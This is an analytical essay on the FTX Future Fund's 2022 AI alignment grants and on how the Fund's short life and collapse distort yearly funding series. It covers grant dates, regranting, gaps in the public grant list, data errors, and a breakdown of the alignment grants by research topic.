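# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 grants and collapse as a break in alignment funding data

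## The Future Fund and the records of alignment funding

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that used grants and investments in 2022 to support projects it expected to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a few of his colleagues. It stopped work in November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt. One of its priorities was artificial intelligence, including AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Most grant records list alignment under the wider heading of AI safety, which also includes training for researchers, policy work and outreach.

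The Fund's short life makes those records harder to use for following the field. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, charts yearly AI safety grants from the major funders, and the Future Fund appears only in 2022. If the Fund gave heavily to one alignment topic, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network), recorded funding for that topic would rise in 2022 and fall in 2023 even if every other funder gave the same amounts as before. A reader could mistake this for a rise and fall in interest in the topic. The loss of the Fund's grants could also hide growth at other funders in 2023.

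### Who paid before 2022, and why people read grant lists

Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety well before 2022. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 and mainly distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 and specialised in small grants, often to individuals. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the LTFF's parent organisation closed it in August 2026 and opened a successor.

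McAleese puts the median AI safety grant at about $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for SFF and $25,000 for LTFF, so a funder's share of the grants made in a year can be quite different from its share of the dollars. About 40% of LTFF's money in 2022 also came from Open Philanthropy, and McAleese had to subtract those transfers to avoid counting the same dollars twice.

Individual donors with cryptocurrency fortunes were also important before FTX. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $4 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, and an anonymous crypto donor gave the institute $15.6 million. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, received $665 million in cryptocurrency, which McAleese left off his chart because the gift was so large. These gifts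 make it hard to use 2021 as a baseline for 2022. The chart also omits company spending, although McAleese estimates that four AI companies together put about $32 million a year into safety research.

People use these lists anyway because they have few alternatives. Grant lists are public and give a sum and a year for each named project. A grant also costs the funder money, so it is better evidence of the funder's judgement than a statement of enthusiasm. Some analyses cover only one year and so need no assumptions about other years. For example, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts one year of SFF's recommendations and finds that about $29 million of $34.33 million went to AI.

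*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis with data to June 2026, compares grants with counts of research papers to judge which research directions rose, which faded, and which were absorbed by other fields. By its figures, grants for AI governance grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and interpretability attracted about 37 times as much research attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. However, McAleese lists a single Open Philanthropy grant of $2.6 million to EleutherAI for interpretability research in November 2023, so the $1 million total is too low and the ratio is too high.

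Even a funder's overall total depends on how it is calculated. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts Open Philanthropy's total at $176.8 million when it adds up individual grants and at about $304.5 million when it uses annual totals.

### The dates a grant can carry

A grant has at least four dates: when the funder decides to make it, announces it, and pays it (perhaps in instalments), and when the recipient spends it. All of this may happen within a few months for a small grant to one researcher, but it can take years for a large one.

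Take an invented case. A fund decides in December 2021 to give a university laboratory $900,000 for three years of work, announces the grant in February 2022, and plans to pay $300,000 each March from 2022 to 2024. The laboratory hires slowly and expects to finish in 2025. The same grant then produces four different yearly series, in thousands of dollars:

| Date used | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
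|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announcement | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Spending | 0 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 100 |

If the fund then goes bankrupt in November 2022, the decision and announcement rows do not change. They still contain $900,000, although the laboratory received only $300,000. The payment row stops after 2022, and the spending row stops some time in 2023, when the laboratory uses up the first instalment. A commitment, meaning money that a funder has promised or announced, can therefore stay in a database long after it has become worthless.

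Most public databases record only one of these dates, usually one close to the decision or the announcement. This is probably because funders publish the lists to tell applicants and other donors what they support, and one date is enough for that. The payment dates are in the funder's accounts, and the spending dates are in the recipient's.

Multi-year grants have a large effect on yearly funding totals. In 2021 Open Philanthropy granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which McAleese cites as an example of the large multi-year grants that make Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary so much. Spread evenly, the grant would come to $2.2 million a year. For 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total AI safety spending at about $9 million, while *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that Open Philanthropy alone gave $43.2 million to technical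 safety, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. The two figures probably differ partly in what they count as safety, but one also measures money spent during the year and the other money granted. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* also warns that organisations account differently for grants they pay over several years, so outsiders who take public numbers at face value can be misled.

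Nor do the entries stay still once a funder has published them. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable funding, tracks several current examples:

- The 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds dropped from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in autumn 2026, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified grants.
- The LTFF's public database had $0.69 million in grants for 2026 at the start of November, while its parent organisation's own payout chart had $1.52 million.
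- SFF withdrew a recommendation in October 2026, days after announcing it, when an earlier grant to the same person had already gone out.
- The OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements by late September 2026 and had paid out nearly $200 million.

None of these funders had collapsed. This is ordinary bookkeeping, and the Future Fund's records have the same problems with a bankruptcy on top.

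### What counts as a break in a series

A break in a series is a jump in the data caused by a change in who or what is counted, rather than by the trend the series is meant to measure. Official statisticians deal with breaks routinely, and the OECD's handbook for statistical agencies has separate guidelines on presenting them and on linking series. *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2020) covers the standard case, in which an agency redesigns a survey and must work out how much of the change in its results comes from the redesign. Central banks also publish corrected figures. The Bank of England's *Further details about break-adjusted levels data* describes an index that compounds each period's growth, measured as the new flow divided by the previous amount outstanding, so that a break in the raw level does not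 count as growth.

For grants, a little algebra separates the two kinds of change. Let $R_t$ be the money recorded for a topic in year $t$, and $g_{f,t}$ the amount from funder $f$. Then

$$R_t - R_{t-1} = \sum_{f \in C}(g_{f,t} - g_{f,t-1}) + \sum_{f \in N} g_{f,t} - \sum_{f \in L} g_{f,t-1}$$

where $C$ is the set of continuing funders, whose grants are on record in both years, $N$ the funders that are new in year $t$, and $L$ those that have left. The Future Fund belongs to $N$ in the step from 2021 to 2022 and to $L$ in the step from 2022 to 2023. If continuing funders give a topic $10 million every year and a new funder adds $6 million in 2022 only, the series runs 10, 16, 10. It rises by 60% and falls by 37.5%, and the first sum is zero both times.

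The idea of a break in the data is harder to apply to grants than to surveys. Redesigning an employment survey changes the measurement but not employment, whereas the Future Fund was a real donor that gave researchers money. Whether 2022 contains a break therefore depends on what the reader wants to measure. The Fund's grants belong in a measure of how much money was available to alignment researchers, subject to the dates above. If the reader wants to know whether funders in general were turning towards a topic, the arrival of one donor with a crypto fortune is mostly a change in who is counted. Excluding the Fund's grants would still lose some evidence, because its staff also had views about which topics were promising.

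### From launch to bankruptcy

The FTX Future Fund announced its launch on 28 February 2022, the date on the launch tweet quoted by the crypto news site ForkLog. The Fund wrote in its launch post that it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Later accounts misstate these figures. One news report said the Fund would spend $1 billion at $100 million a year, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes about $160 million as a pledge at launch, though that was roughly what the Fund had committed by the start of September.

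The launch team was Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. They had no specialist programme officers for AI or any other area. Their main goal for 2022 was to test grantmaking methods that could be greatly scaled up, and they planned to choose areas of specialisation afterwards. The mix of alignment topics they funded must therefore partly reflect who happened to apply and whom the grantmakers happened to know, which matters for anyone who reads the grants as a ranking of those topics.

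As one test, the Fund ran an open call, publishing a list of project ideas and inviting nonprofits and companies to apply for any amount. The round closed on 21 March and drew about 1,700 applications. The Fund then stopped accepting applications and said it had no current plans to resume, so this source of grants was a one-off even before the bankruptcy.

The FTX Future Fund also began testing regranting at launch, giving outside individuals budgets from which to recommend grants. It invited a first cohort of 21 regrantors, with typical budgets from $250,000 to a few million dollars and about six months to use them. Regrantors had to find the projects themselves. The Fund's staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the foundation's charitable status, and then arranged payment. They were less likely to approve money for organisations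 already supported by funders in effective altruism, the movement to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, from which much of this money came. That preference would have steered money towards people with no earlier grants on record, so a newcomer may appear in the 2022 data more because of it than because of a new interest in the topic.

When a commenter asked what the Fund would add to Open Philanthropy, the team replied that its work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's. The Fund may therefore have paid for some projects that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. If so, the Fund also affected the 2022 records of Open Philanthropy, which continued making grants after the Fund collapsed.

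On 23 September 2022, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* for work that changed the Fund's assumptions about AI, with entries open until 23 December. They published their own probabilities for entrants to try to change. For example, they estimated that if someone built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any job a human can) by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its future through losing control of it. An analysis that moved them to 7% or to 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved them below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. They also promised at least six smaller prizes. The total could have been a few hundred thousand dollars or several million, depending on the entries, so the commitment had no fixed amount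 to enter in a table.

FTX failed within two months. It had lent customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also owned, and could not pay customers when they rushed to withdraw their money in early November. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The Future Fund's team resigned as FTX collapsed. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dates the resignation to 10 November; a summary of a Reuters report by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) says the team announced it on 11 November, the day of the bankruptcy filing. In their open letter, the team wrote that there appeared to be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", apologised, and condemned any deception or dishonesty by FTX's leadership. According to the ABI summary,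 some university researchers never received the money the Fund had promised, while others tried to repay their grants for fear of a clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate recovers money the company paid out before it failed.

Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the Future Fund's prize announcement saying that payment now seemed very unlikely, and pointed entrants to a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning. Open Philanthropy called its contest the "spiritual successor" to the Fund's, offered a total of $225,000 to six winners, and accepted any work first posted on or after 23 September 2022, the day the Fund had announced its own prize. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners, chosen from 135 submissions, on 29 September 2023. An essay written for the Future Fund's prize in October 2022 could therefore appear in funding records as a 2023 Open Philanthropy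 prize.

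## What the Future Fund's own tables show and leave out

The most detailed figures on the Future Fund's giving come from its first public update, which Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) published as *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. Four months after the launch, the Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The update sorts them by area:

| Area | Grants and investments | Dollars |
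|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20M |
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34M |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30M |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8M |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10M |
| Other | 17 | $16M |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3M |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7M |
| Space governance | 7 | under $1M |
| Great power relations | 6 | $2M |
| Research that can help us improve | 4 | $1M |

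AI had more grants than any other area but came third in money. The counts add up to 262, so each grant is listed under only one area, and some money that helped AI safety must be counted under other areas. For example, the Fund gave about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, and $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss alignment.

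The update also splits the grants by how the Fund found them. Staff-led grants are the ones that the Fund's own staff found and chose. The percentages below follow from the update's figures:

| Source of the grant | All grants | All dollars | AI grants | AI dollars | AI share of grants | AI share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M | 36% | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M | 22% | 19% |
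| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M | 4% | 7% |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M | 29% | 15% |

The update rounds to the nearest million, so the dollar columns do not quite add up, and it gives the open call as $26 million in one place and $27 million in another.

### How regranting and the open call worked

In early April the Fund expanded regranting from its first cohort to more than 100 people. The smallest budgets were now $100,000, and more people had budgets near the bottom of the range than near the top. More than 50 others, called grant recommenders, had no budget but could send proposals through a short form, and staff gave their views some weight. The Fund partly randomised who got which role to compare the two. It set aside more than $100 million for the trial, which was due to end in September.

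The Fund's staff approved regrantors' recommendations by default unless screening turned up a problem, and they usually answered within 72 hours. Regrantors could recommend grants to people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest, as Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) explained in a reply under *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*. The Fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the Fund later backed the same projects itself. Paying for volume may have slightly increased the number of grants.

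By mid-June, regrantors had used less than a third of the money set aside for them. More than half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. So the 60 AI regrants came from fewer than half of the regrantors, possibly from only a few.

Nobody outside the Fund can check this, because the Fund kept the regrantors' names private. Commenters under the June update mostly defended the policy. Ryan Carey, for instance, argued that a public list would make the system easy to game. That seems right, but keeping the names private also makes the grants harder to interpret as evidence about alignment topics, because ten regrants for one topic could reflect the judgement of ten people or the enthusiasm of one.

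The regrants also provide some evidence of the staff's views. Beckstead and colleagues estimated that they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, without giving regrantors any special deference. They also thought that they would not have heard of most of these opportunities otherwise. Regranting was the model that excited them most. After the Fund collapsed, Manifund adopted it and credited the Future Fund in *Announcing Manifund Regrants*.

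The open call was more selective. The Fund accepted 69 of more than 1,700 applications, or 4%. First reviewers gave a fifth of the applications a score of at least 6 out of 10, and the Fund accepted 18% of those. About 60 of the 69 successful applications had therefore received at least a 6 from their first reviewer.

The team had hoped that the open call would attract company founders and others from outside its usual circles, but most of the applications that interested it came from people who already worked in its priority areas or belonged to the effective altruism movement. The one notable exception it named in alignment was Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell. A commenter argued that three weeks gave an outsider with a full-time job very little time to hear about the call and work out a proposal. If so, the 15 AI grants from the open call are weak evidence about how many people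 outside the field wanted to work on alignment.

The team expected staff-led grants to be less novel and thought the best of them would mostly have found funding anyway. It said its experience had generally matched its expectations. This fits the team's earlier remark about how closely its work followed Open Philanthropy's.

### Why AI had 29% of the grants and 15% of the dollars

AI's share of the grants and its share of the dollars were almost the same among regrants (36% and 35%) and close in the open call, so the main reason is not that AI projects were cheap compared with, say, vaccine trials.

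The gap comes mostly from combining the three sources. Regrants averaged about $185,000 and staff-led grants about $2.9 million. Four-fifths of the AI grants were regrants. The staff controlled more than half of the money but made only one AI grant. If the staff had given AI the same share of their dollars as regrantors did, the AI total would have been about $41 million, or 31% of everything the Fund gave.

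A few grants also dominate the dollar totals. The 41 grants of at least $500,000 account for $109 million of the $132 million, while the 119 grants under $50,000 total about $2 million. A $5 million regrant to Ought, for an AI research assistant called Elicit, almost certainly belongs in the AI row, because the update describes it as contributing to research on alignment risk. That regrant and the one staff-led AI grant are two of the 76 AI grants but make up about half of the AI dollars. The other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000.

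Ranking alignment topics by number of grants could therefore give the opposite result from ranking them by dollars. A topic with many student projects would rank above a topic with one well-funded organisation by number of grants, but below it by dollars. Grant counts better show how many people found support, and dollar totals better show where most of the money went. Neither measures how highly the Fund ranked a topic, because regrantors chose most of the AI grants and the staff chose most of the large grants.

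### How much of this appears on the public list

The tables give totals, but researchers need names and descriptions to sort the grants by topic. They have to get these from the list on the Fund's website, which had one page for regrants and one for other grants. The Fund called the list a "wide selection" of its grants and investments, so it did not claim the list was complete.

A copy of the list from late July 2022 has 112 entries totaling $91.3 million. The first 46 are regrants. Of these, 45 have the word "regrant" in their descriptions, and the other, a grant to the Confido Institute for forecasting software, is listed among them. The table below compares the copy with the June figures. Some entries may date from after mid-June, so the copy could cover less of the June grants than the table shows.

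| Size of grant | Regrants, June tables | Regrants, July list | Other grants, June tables | Other grants, July list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| $50,000 to under $500,000 | 47 | 28 | 55 | 41 |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | 5 | 30 | 24 |
| Total | 168 | 46 | 94 | 66 |

The list includes 43% of the grants and 69% of the dollars. Small regrants are by far the largest gap, with 97 of 110 missing. If the update's rounded total of $2 million for all 110 is about right, the missing ones averaged roughly $16,000.

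No regrant on the list is smaller than $25,000. Beckstead and colleagues mention more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety, all of which must be missing. They also mention more than 30 grants for developing talent and changing careers, which started at $1,450. A few of the larger ones are on the list, such as three months of AI safety research for Thomas Kwa, but any under $25,000 must be missing too.

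The gap also affects grants outside AI. The pandemic preparedness group 1Day Sooner told Bloomberg that it had received $25,000 from the Fund in May 2022, but the July copy lists only its later $350,000 grant.

Judging by their descriptions, about 20 of the listed regrants are for AI, compared with 60 in the June table. About 13 of the other entries are for AI, totaling $5.2 million, close to the table's 15 open-call AI grants totaling $5 million. So the list probably includes most of the alignment work that applicants proposed directly to the Fund, but only about a third of the AI projects that regrantors found.

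The missing alignment work therefore includes many first research projects, summer study and early career changes. If nearly all the student grants were for AI, they alone could make up more than a quarter of the Fund's AI grants by number, but only about 2% by dollar value. Nobody knows which alignment topics the students worked on, so their grants can't be reliably added back to a count by topic.

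This is a particular problem for comparisons with LTFF, which made many small grants. A comparison of the Future Fund's list with LTFF's public records would understate the Future Fund's interest in newcomers.

The list also omits six of the 11 regrants of at least $500,000. Those six total about $13.5 million. Most of that money probably went to areas other than AI, because the AI regrants on the list already account for about $7.5 million of the $11 million in the table.

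### The staff-led AI grant of $5 million

The one staff-led AI grant has no evident match on the list. The only two entries for exactly $5 million are the regrant to Ought and a grant to the Atlas Fellowship for high school students' scholarships. The Atlas grant fits the staff-led total of $5 million for "empowering exceptional people". The next largest AI entry after Ought's, Levine's $1.5 million, came from the open call.

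Court records suggest one candidate, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center, according to an October 2023 motion by FTX's new management, which Bloomberg Law covered in *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* dates the payments to between May and September 2022. The managers asked the court for a subpoena after the Center declined their request for information.

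A $5 million grant from the spring could be part of that money, but these reports don't connect the two. They don't break the $6.5 million down into grants or show whether regrantors or staff chose them. Some of the payments may also have come after the June update. It is best to leave the $5 million unclassified, even though a quarter of the Fund's AI dollars in June then have no known topic.

### Later totals and copying errors

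By 1 September 2022 the Fund had committed more than $160 million, at least $28 million more than in June. The team had said in June that it was likely to make about $25 million more in grants soon, so much of the increase may have been decisions already under way. The Fund did not publish new tables with the September figure, so it is unknown how much of the extra money was for AI.

The public list also grew. In late November, Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* reported that it had roughly 200 recipients. A person familiar with the Fund told the reporters that the list was incomplete because staff updated it quarterly and the next update was due.

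In December 2022, Smith (2022) asked in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* whether archived copies of the grant pages were more or less complete. Marcus Abramovitch replied that he was fairly sure they had everything, and calculated a total of $132,745,920. The archived pages cannot have been complete, because the Fund had committed more than $160 million by September. Abramovitch's figure is almost the same as the June total, but this is probably a coincidence between an incomplete list from the autumn and a full total from June.

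The list also had entries that should not have been there. The research organisation MITRE told Bloomberg that the Fund had offered it $485,000 in May for work on bioweapons, but that it had decided not to finalise the gift and had asked the Fund to take the grant off its website. The July copy still has it. A reader commenting under *Announcing the Future Fund* noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship had been on the website on 31 August but was later gone, and asked what had happened to it. The same reader found that a grant to Michael Robkin for protective equipment was on the main list but did not appear under the filter for open-call grants or the one for staff-led grants.

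The July copy introduces an error by dating all 112 grants 27 July 2022, although the Fund had offered MITRE its money in May and had decided on most open-call applications within about two weeks. A monthly chart based on the copy would show $91.3 million in July and nothing in the spring. The wrong dates don't affect the yearly total, but they make the copy useless for seeing whether the Fund's interest in AI changed during 2022.

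A later aggregator of grant data made a worse error for anyone studying alignment. The Fund gave $250,000 to Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects the views of academic experts in many fields. The aggregator assigns this grant to Apollo Research, an unrelated AI safety group. An analysis by topic would therefore overcount AI safety funding by $250,000, more than twice the average AI regrant excluding Ought. Checking each recipient against the Fund's own description of the grant is the best protection against such errors.

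Journalists have also reported the Fund's commitments as payments. The ABI summary of Reuters's report says the Fund "had spent" $132 million by June. Beckstead and colleagues wrote only that they had made grants and investments worth that much, and the Fund had not paid out some of the money when FTX failed.

### The investment in Anthropic

Little of the largest figure in the press was Future Fund money. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a New York Times estimate that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. According to the article, $500 million of this was for Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and $30 million was Future Fund money for AI safety. The $30 million is plausible for the autumn, given the $20 million figure for June, and is close to the $32 million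 in McAleese's chart.

The $500 million bought shares in Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* reported on 29 April 2022 that Bankman-Fried had led the company's $580 million funding round. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind SFF, also took part. According to Blockworks, Bankman-Fried invested through Alameda and FTX, and the FTX estate, the court-supervised body that collects FTX's assets to pay its creditors, ended up with about 8% of Anthropic. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported that the estate later arranged to sell most of that stake for $884 million.

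FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic fits better with company spending than with grants. Anthropic presented itself as a safety company and did alignment research, which is a reason to count the investment as AI safety funding. But the company also spent money on building and running AI models, and no public data show how much of FTX's money went to safety. The investment was also 25 times the Future Fund's AI total in June, so including it would obscure every other change in the 2022 data.

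The Future Fund's own totals also include investments, on a much smaller scale. The July copy lists eight, worth $19 million together, and more than half of that money went to HelixNano for trials of a Covid-19 vaccine. None of the eight was for alignment research, so leaving them out would lower the Fund's overall total without changing the amount it granted for alignment.

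## The Future Fund's alignment grants sorted by topic

Judging by their descriptions, 33 entries in the July copy of the Future Fund's list were for AI, totaling about $12.7 million. Only 12 of the descriptions mention a specific problem in alignment research. These 12 grants total $9.35 million, and more than half of that was for Ought, the maker of Elicit, so any ranking of topics depends heavily on how one classifies that grant. The amounts are what the Fund listed, which may differ from what it paid.

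### The sorting rule

The sort includes a grant if its description names a research problem in getting AI systems to do what people intend, and if the money supports research on that problem or a contest for such research. Each grant goes to a single topic at its full listed amount, even when it covers several years of work. The rule leaves out 21 of the 33 AI entries:

| Kind of AI entry | Entries | Dollars |
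|---|---|---|
| Alignment research on a named problem | 12 | $9,345,000 |
| Safety research with no named problem | 7 | $332,600 |
| Training programmes | 5 | $1,135,000 |
| Policy, forecasting, books, outreach and other work | 9 | $1,927,000 |

The seven research grants with no named problem were for individuals, such as $50,000 for David Xu to spend six months on AI safety. The last row includes a survey of AI researchers, a quantitative model of AI risk and a book by Brian Christian on human values.

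The 12 sorted grants cover six topics:

- AI-assisted supervision uses AI to help people check work that they could not judge well alone. Ought's $5 million was for Elicit. Gabriel Recchia at Cambridge received $380,000 to train versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to find flaws in other models' arguments, and to test whether this helped non-experts judge those arguments.
- Theory uses mathematics and careful argument to work out what an aligned system would be and how anyone could know. Lionel Levine's group at Cornell received $1.5 million. A mathematician's post at ALTER, an Israeli research organisation, received $200,000 for work with Vanessa Kosoy on a theory of learning agents. A student contest on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer, received $100,000.
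- Learning human values means inferring what people want from their choices, demonstrations or feedback. Anca Dragan at Berkeley received $800,000, Daniel Brown at Utah $280,000, and the MineRL BASALT contest, in which teams train agents to play Minecraft, $155,000.
- Research on deception asks how AI systems might come to mislead people. Sergey Levine at Berkeley, a different researcher from Lionel Levine, received $600,000 to study deception and persuasion by language models that also learn by reinforcement.
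- Inverse scaling is the tendency of larger language models to do worse than smaller ones on certain tasks. A contest to find such tasks received $250,000.
- Robustness research tries to keep models reliable when someone feeds them misleading inputs, and trojan research looks for hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. A trojan detection contest received $50,000 and prizes for robustness papers $30,000.

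Inverse scaling can be counted as an alignment topic because, as McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inverse Scaling*, it shows what can go wrong when developers train a model on a stand-in for what they want. A language model learns to predict text, and getting better at that can make it worse at following an instruction. In one of the contest's winning tasks, the model had to repeat a sentence that contained a mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake as instructed, while larger ones more often fixed it.

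Some other choices are debatable. Peter Hrosso received $230,000 to train language models to represent probabilities over answers to prediction-market questions. This might help people judge how far to trust a model, but there is no mention of alignment in the grant's description, so it is not included here. Eliciting Latent Knowledge could also go under supervision, because it concerns what people can learn from a model they cannot check. It is under theory here because most of the early work on it consisted of proposing methods and looking for cases where they would fail.

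| Topic | Grants | Dollars | Share of dollars | Share without Ought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted supervision | 2 | $5,380,000 | 58% | 9% |
| Theory | 3 | $1,800,000 | 19% | 41% |
| Learning human values | 3 | $1,235,000 | 13% | 28% |
| Deception | 1 | $600,000 | 6% | 14% |
| Inverse scaling | 1 | $250,000 | 3% | 6% |
| Robustness and trojans | 2 | $80,000 | 1% | 2% |
| Total | 12 | $9,345,000 | 100% | 100% |

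Without Ought's funding, the total falls to $4,345,000 and supervision drops from first place to fourth. The other topics keep their order, but theory's share more than doubles, only because the total is smaller.

Every topic gets most of its money from one grant, and Ought is the extreme case. Lionel Levine's grant is 83% of the theory total, and Dragan's is 65% of the total for learning human values. Without the Ought and Levine grants, learning human values would come first with 43%, and theory would fall to 11%, behind deception and supervision.

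### Does Elicit count as alignment research?

In its description of the grant, the Fund connects Ought's research assistant to alignment through "process-based systems", in which people supervise the steps a system takes as well as its final answer. The worry is that a system judged only on its answers can learn to produce results that look good for bad reasons. A tool that splits research into steps people can inspect would be a way to test process-based supervision on real work.

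Open Philanthropy also considered Ought's research on factored cognition, which means breaking a hard question into smaller ones, relevant to alignment. Its *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists a grant of $1,593,333 under risks from advanced AI. But it made the grant before Elicit became Ought's main project. Open Philanthropy noted that Ought planned to start with conceptual research and prototypes, and expected to move towards applications over time.

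By the time of the Future Fund's grant, Ought was building Elicit, a tool for finding and summarizing papers. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023), which describes a later grant of $358,000, calls Ought a "product-driven research lab" and mentions its research on supervising processes separately from Elicit. According to Longterm Wiki, Ought has since dissolved into Elicit. Elicit could be used for work unrelated to alignment, such as finding papers on malaria, and much of the cost of building a good search and summary tool would have been the same if nobody at Ought had cared about alignment.

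The fairest answer is probably that some of the $5 million was for alignment research, but there is no public breakdown. It is still possible to work out how much would have to count for supervision to stay ahead of theory. If $x$ is the share of Ought's grant that counts, supervision leads when

$$0.38 + 5x > 1.8$$

in millions of dollars, which means that $x$ must be more than 28%, or about $1.4 million. A reader who counts half of the grant would still put supervision first, with 42% of the total against theory's 26%. A reader who counts a fifth would put theory first.

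Whatever share of the Ought grant counts as supervision research, the grant is weak evidence that funders in general were turning towards supervision in 2022. The EA Forum's *Ought* page lists Ought's funding up to July 2022 as $5 million from the Future Fund, over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $800,000 from SFF and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation. The Future Fund's grant was larger than the other three amounts combined, but it was a regrant, so it may reflect one regrantor's enthusiasm for an organisation that other funders had already supported for years.

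### Where to put the training programmes

The five training entries are ML Safety Scholars ($490,000), AI Safety Camp ($290,000), AI Safety Support ($200,000), Apart Research ($95,000) and a summer residency in Berkeley ($60,000). Apart Research's grant was only partly for training, since it was also for a platform for sharing research ideas. If the five were a separate topic, they would rank just below learning human values in dollars and first in number of grants.

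Assigning the five programmes to topics can change the ranking a good deal. ML Safety Scholars paid for up to 100 students to spend nine weeks studying machine learning and technical topics in safety. Robustness is a standard part of such courses, so a sorter could reasonably put the programme under robustness and trojans. That would raise the topic's total from $80,000 to $570,000 and, with Ought left out, move it from last place to fourth, above supervision and $30,000 behind deception. If all five programmes instead went under learning human values, that topic would have $2.37 million and would overtake theory.

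The grant descriptions offer little support for any of these assignments. AI Safety Camp's money was for its directors' salaries and the costs of a physical camp, and participants could work on many different problems. Dividing the training money among the topics in proportion to their research grants would leave each topic's share unchanged. It is better to leave the programmes out of the topic totals and report them separately.

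Someone following a topic over several years should still track training grants. A student who attended a course in 2022 might have published on interpretability in 2024, and no funder's 2022 total for that topic would include the cost of the course.

### Ranking by dollars and by number of grants

Theory and learning human values received the most grants, with three each. Supervision and robustness received two each, though supervision received 67 times as much money. Without the grant to Ought, supervision has one grant and the rest of the ranking is unchanged.

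Grant counts are less sensitive than dollar totals to one large grant, but with so few grants, they are sensitive to how each one is sorted. Moving the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest from theory to supervision would give supervision as many grants as learning human values and leave theory with two. The same move would shift only 1% of the total dollars.

The seven research grants with no named problem create a larger difficulty for counting grants by topic. They outnumber the grants for any topic but are worth less in total than Recchia's grant alone. If most of them were for one topic, that topic would have the most grants, but its dollar total would barely change. The many small grants missing from the public list could have the same effect.

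Dollar totals also partly measure how expensive each kind of work is. The $200,000 for ALTER covered between one and a half and three years of one mathematician's salary, while Lionel Levine's $1.5 million supported a professor with students and collaborators. Neither measure is a good guide to how many people took part in a contest. The MineRL BASALT contest is one entry, but Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, count 446 participants in 63 teams. They think most of the growth since the previous year came from less experienced teams, so the 446 participants should not be counted as new alignment researchers.

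### Prizes and one-off contests

Five of the 12 grants were for contests or prizes. They total $585,000, or 6% of the money (13% excluding Ought). They make up all the funding for inverse scaling and for robustness and trojans.

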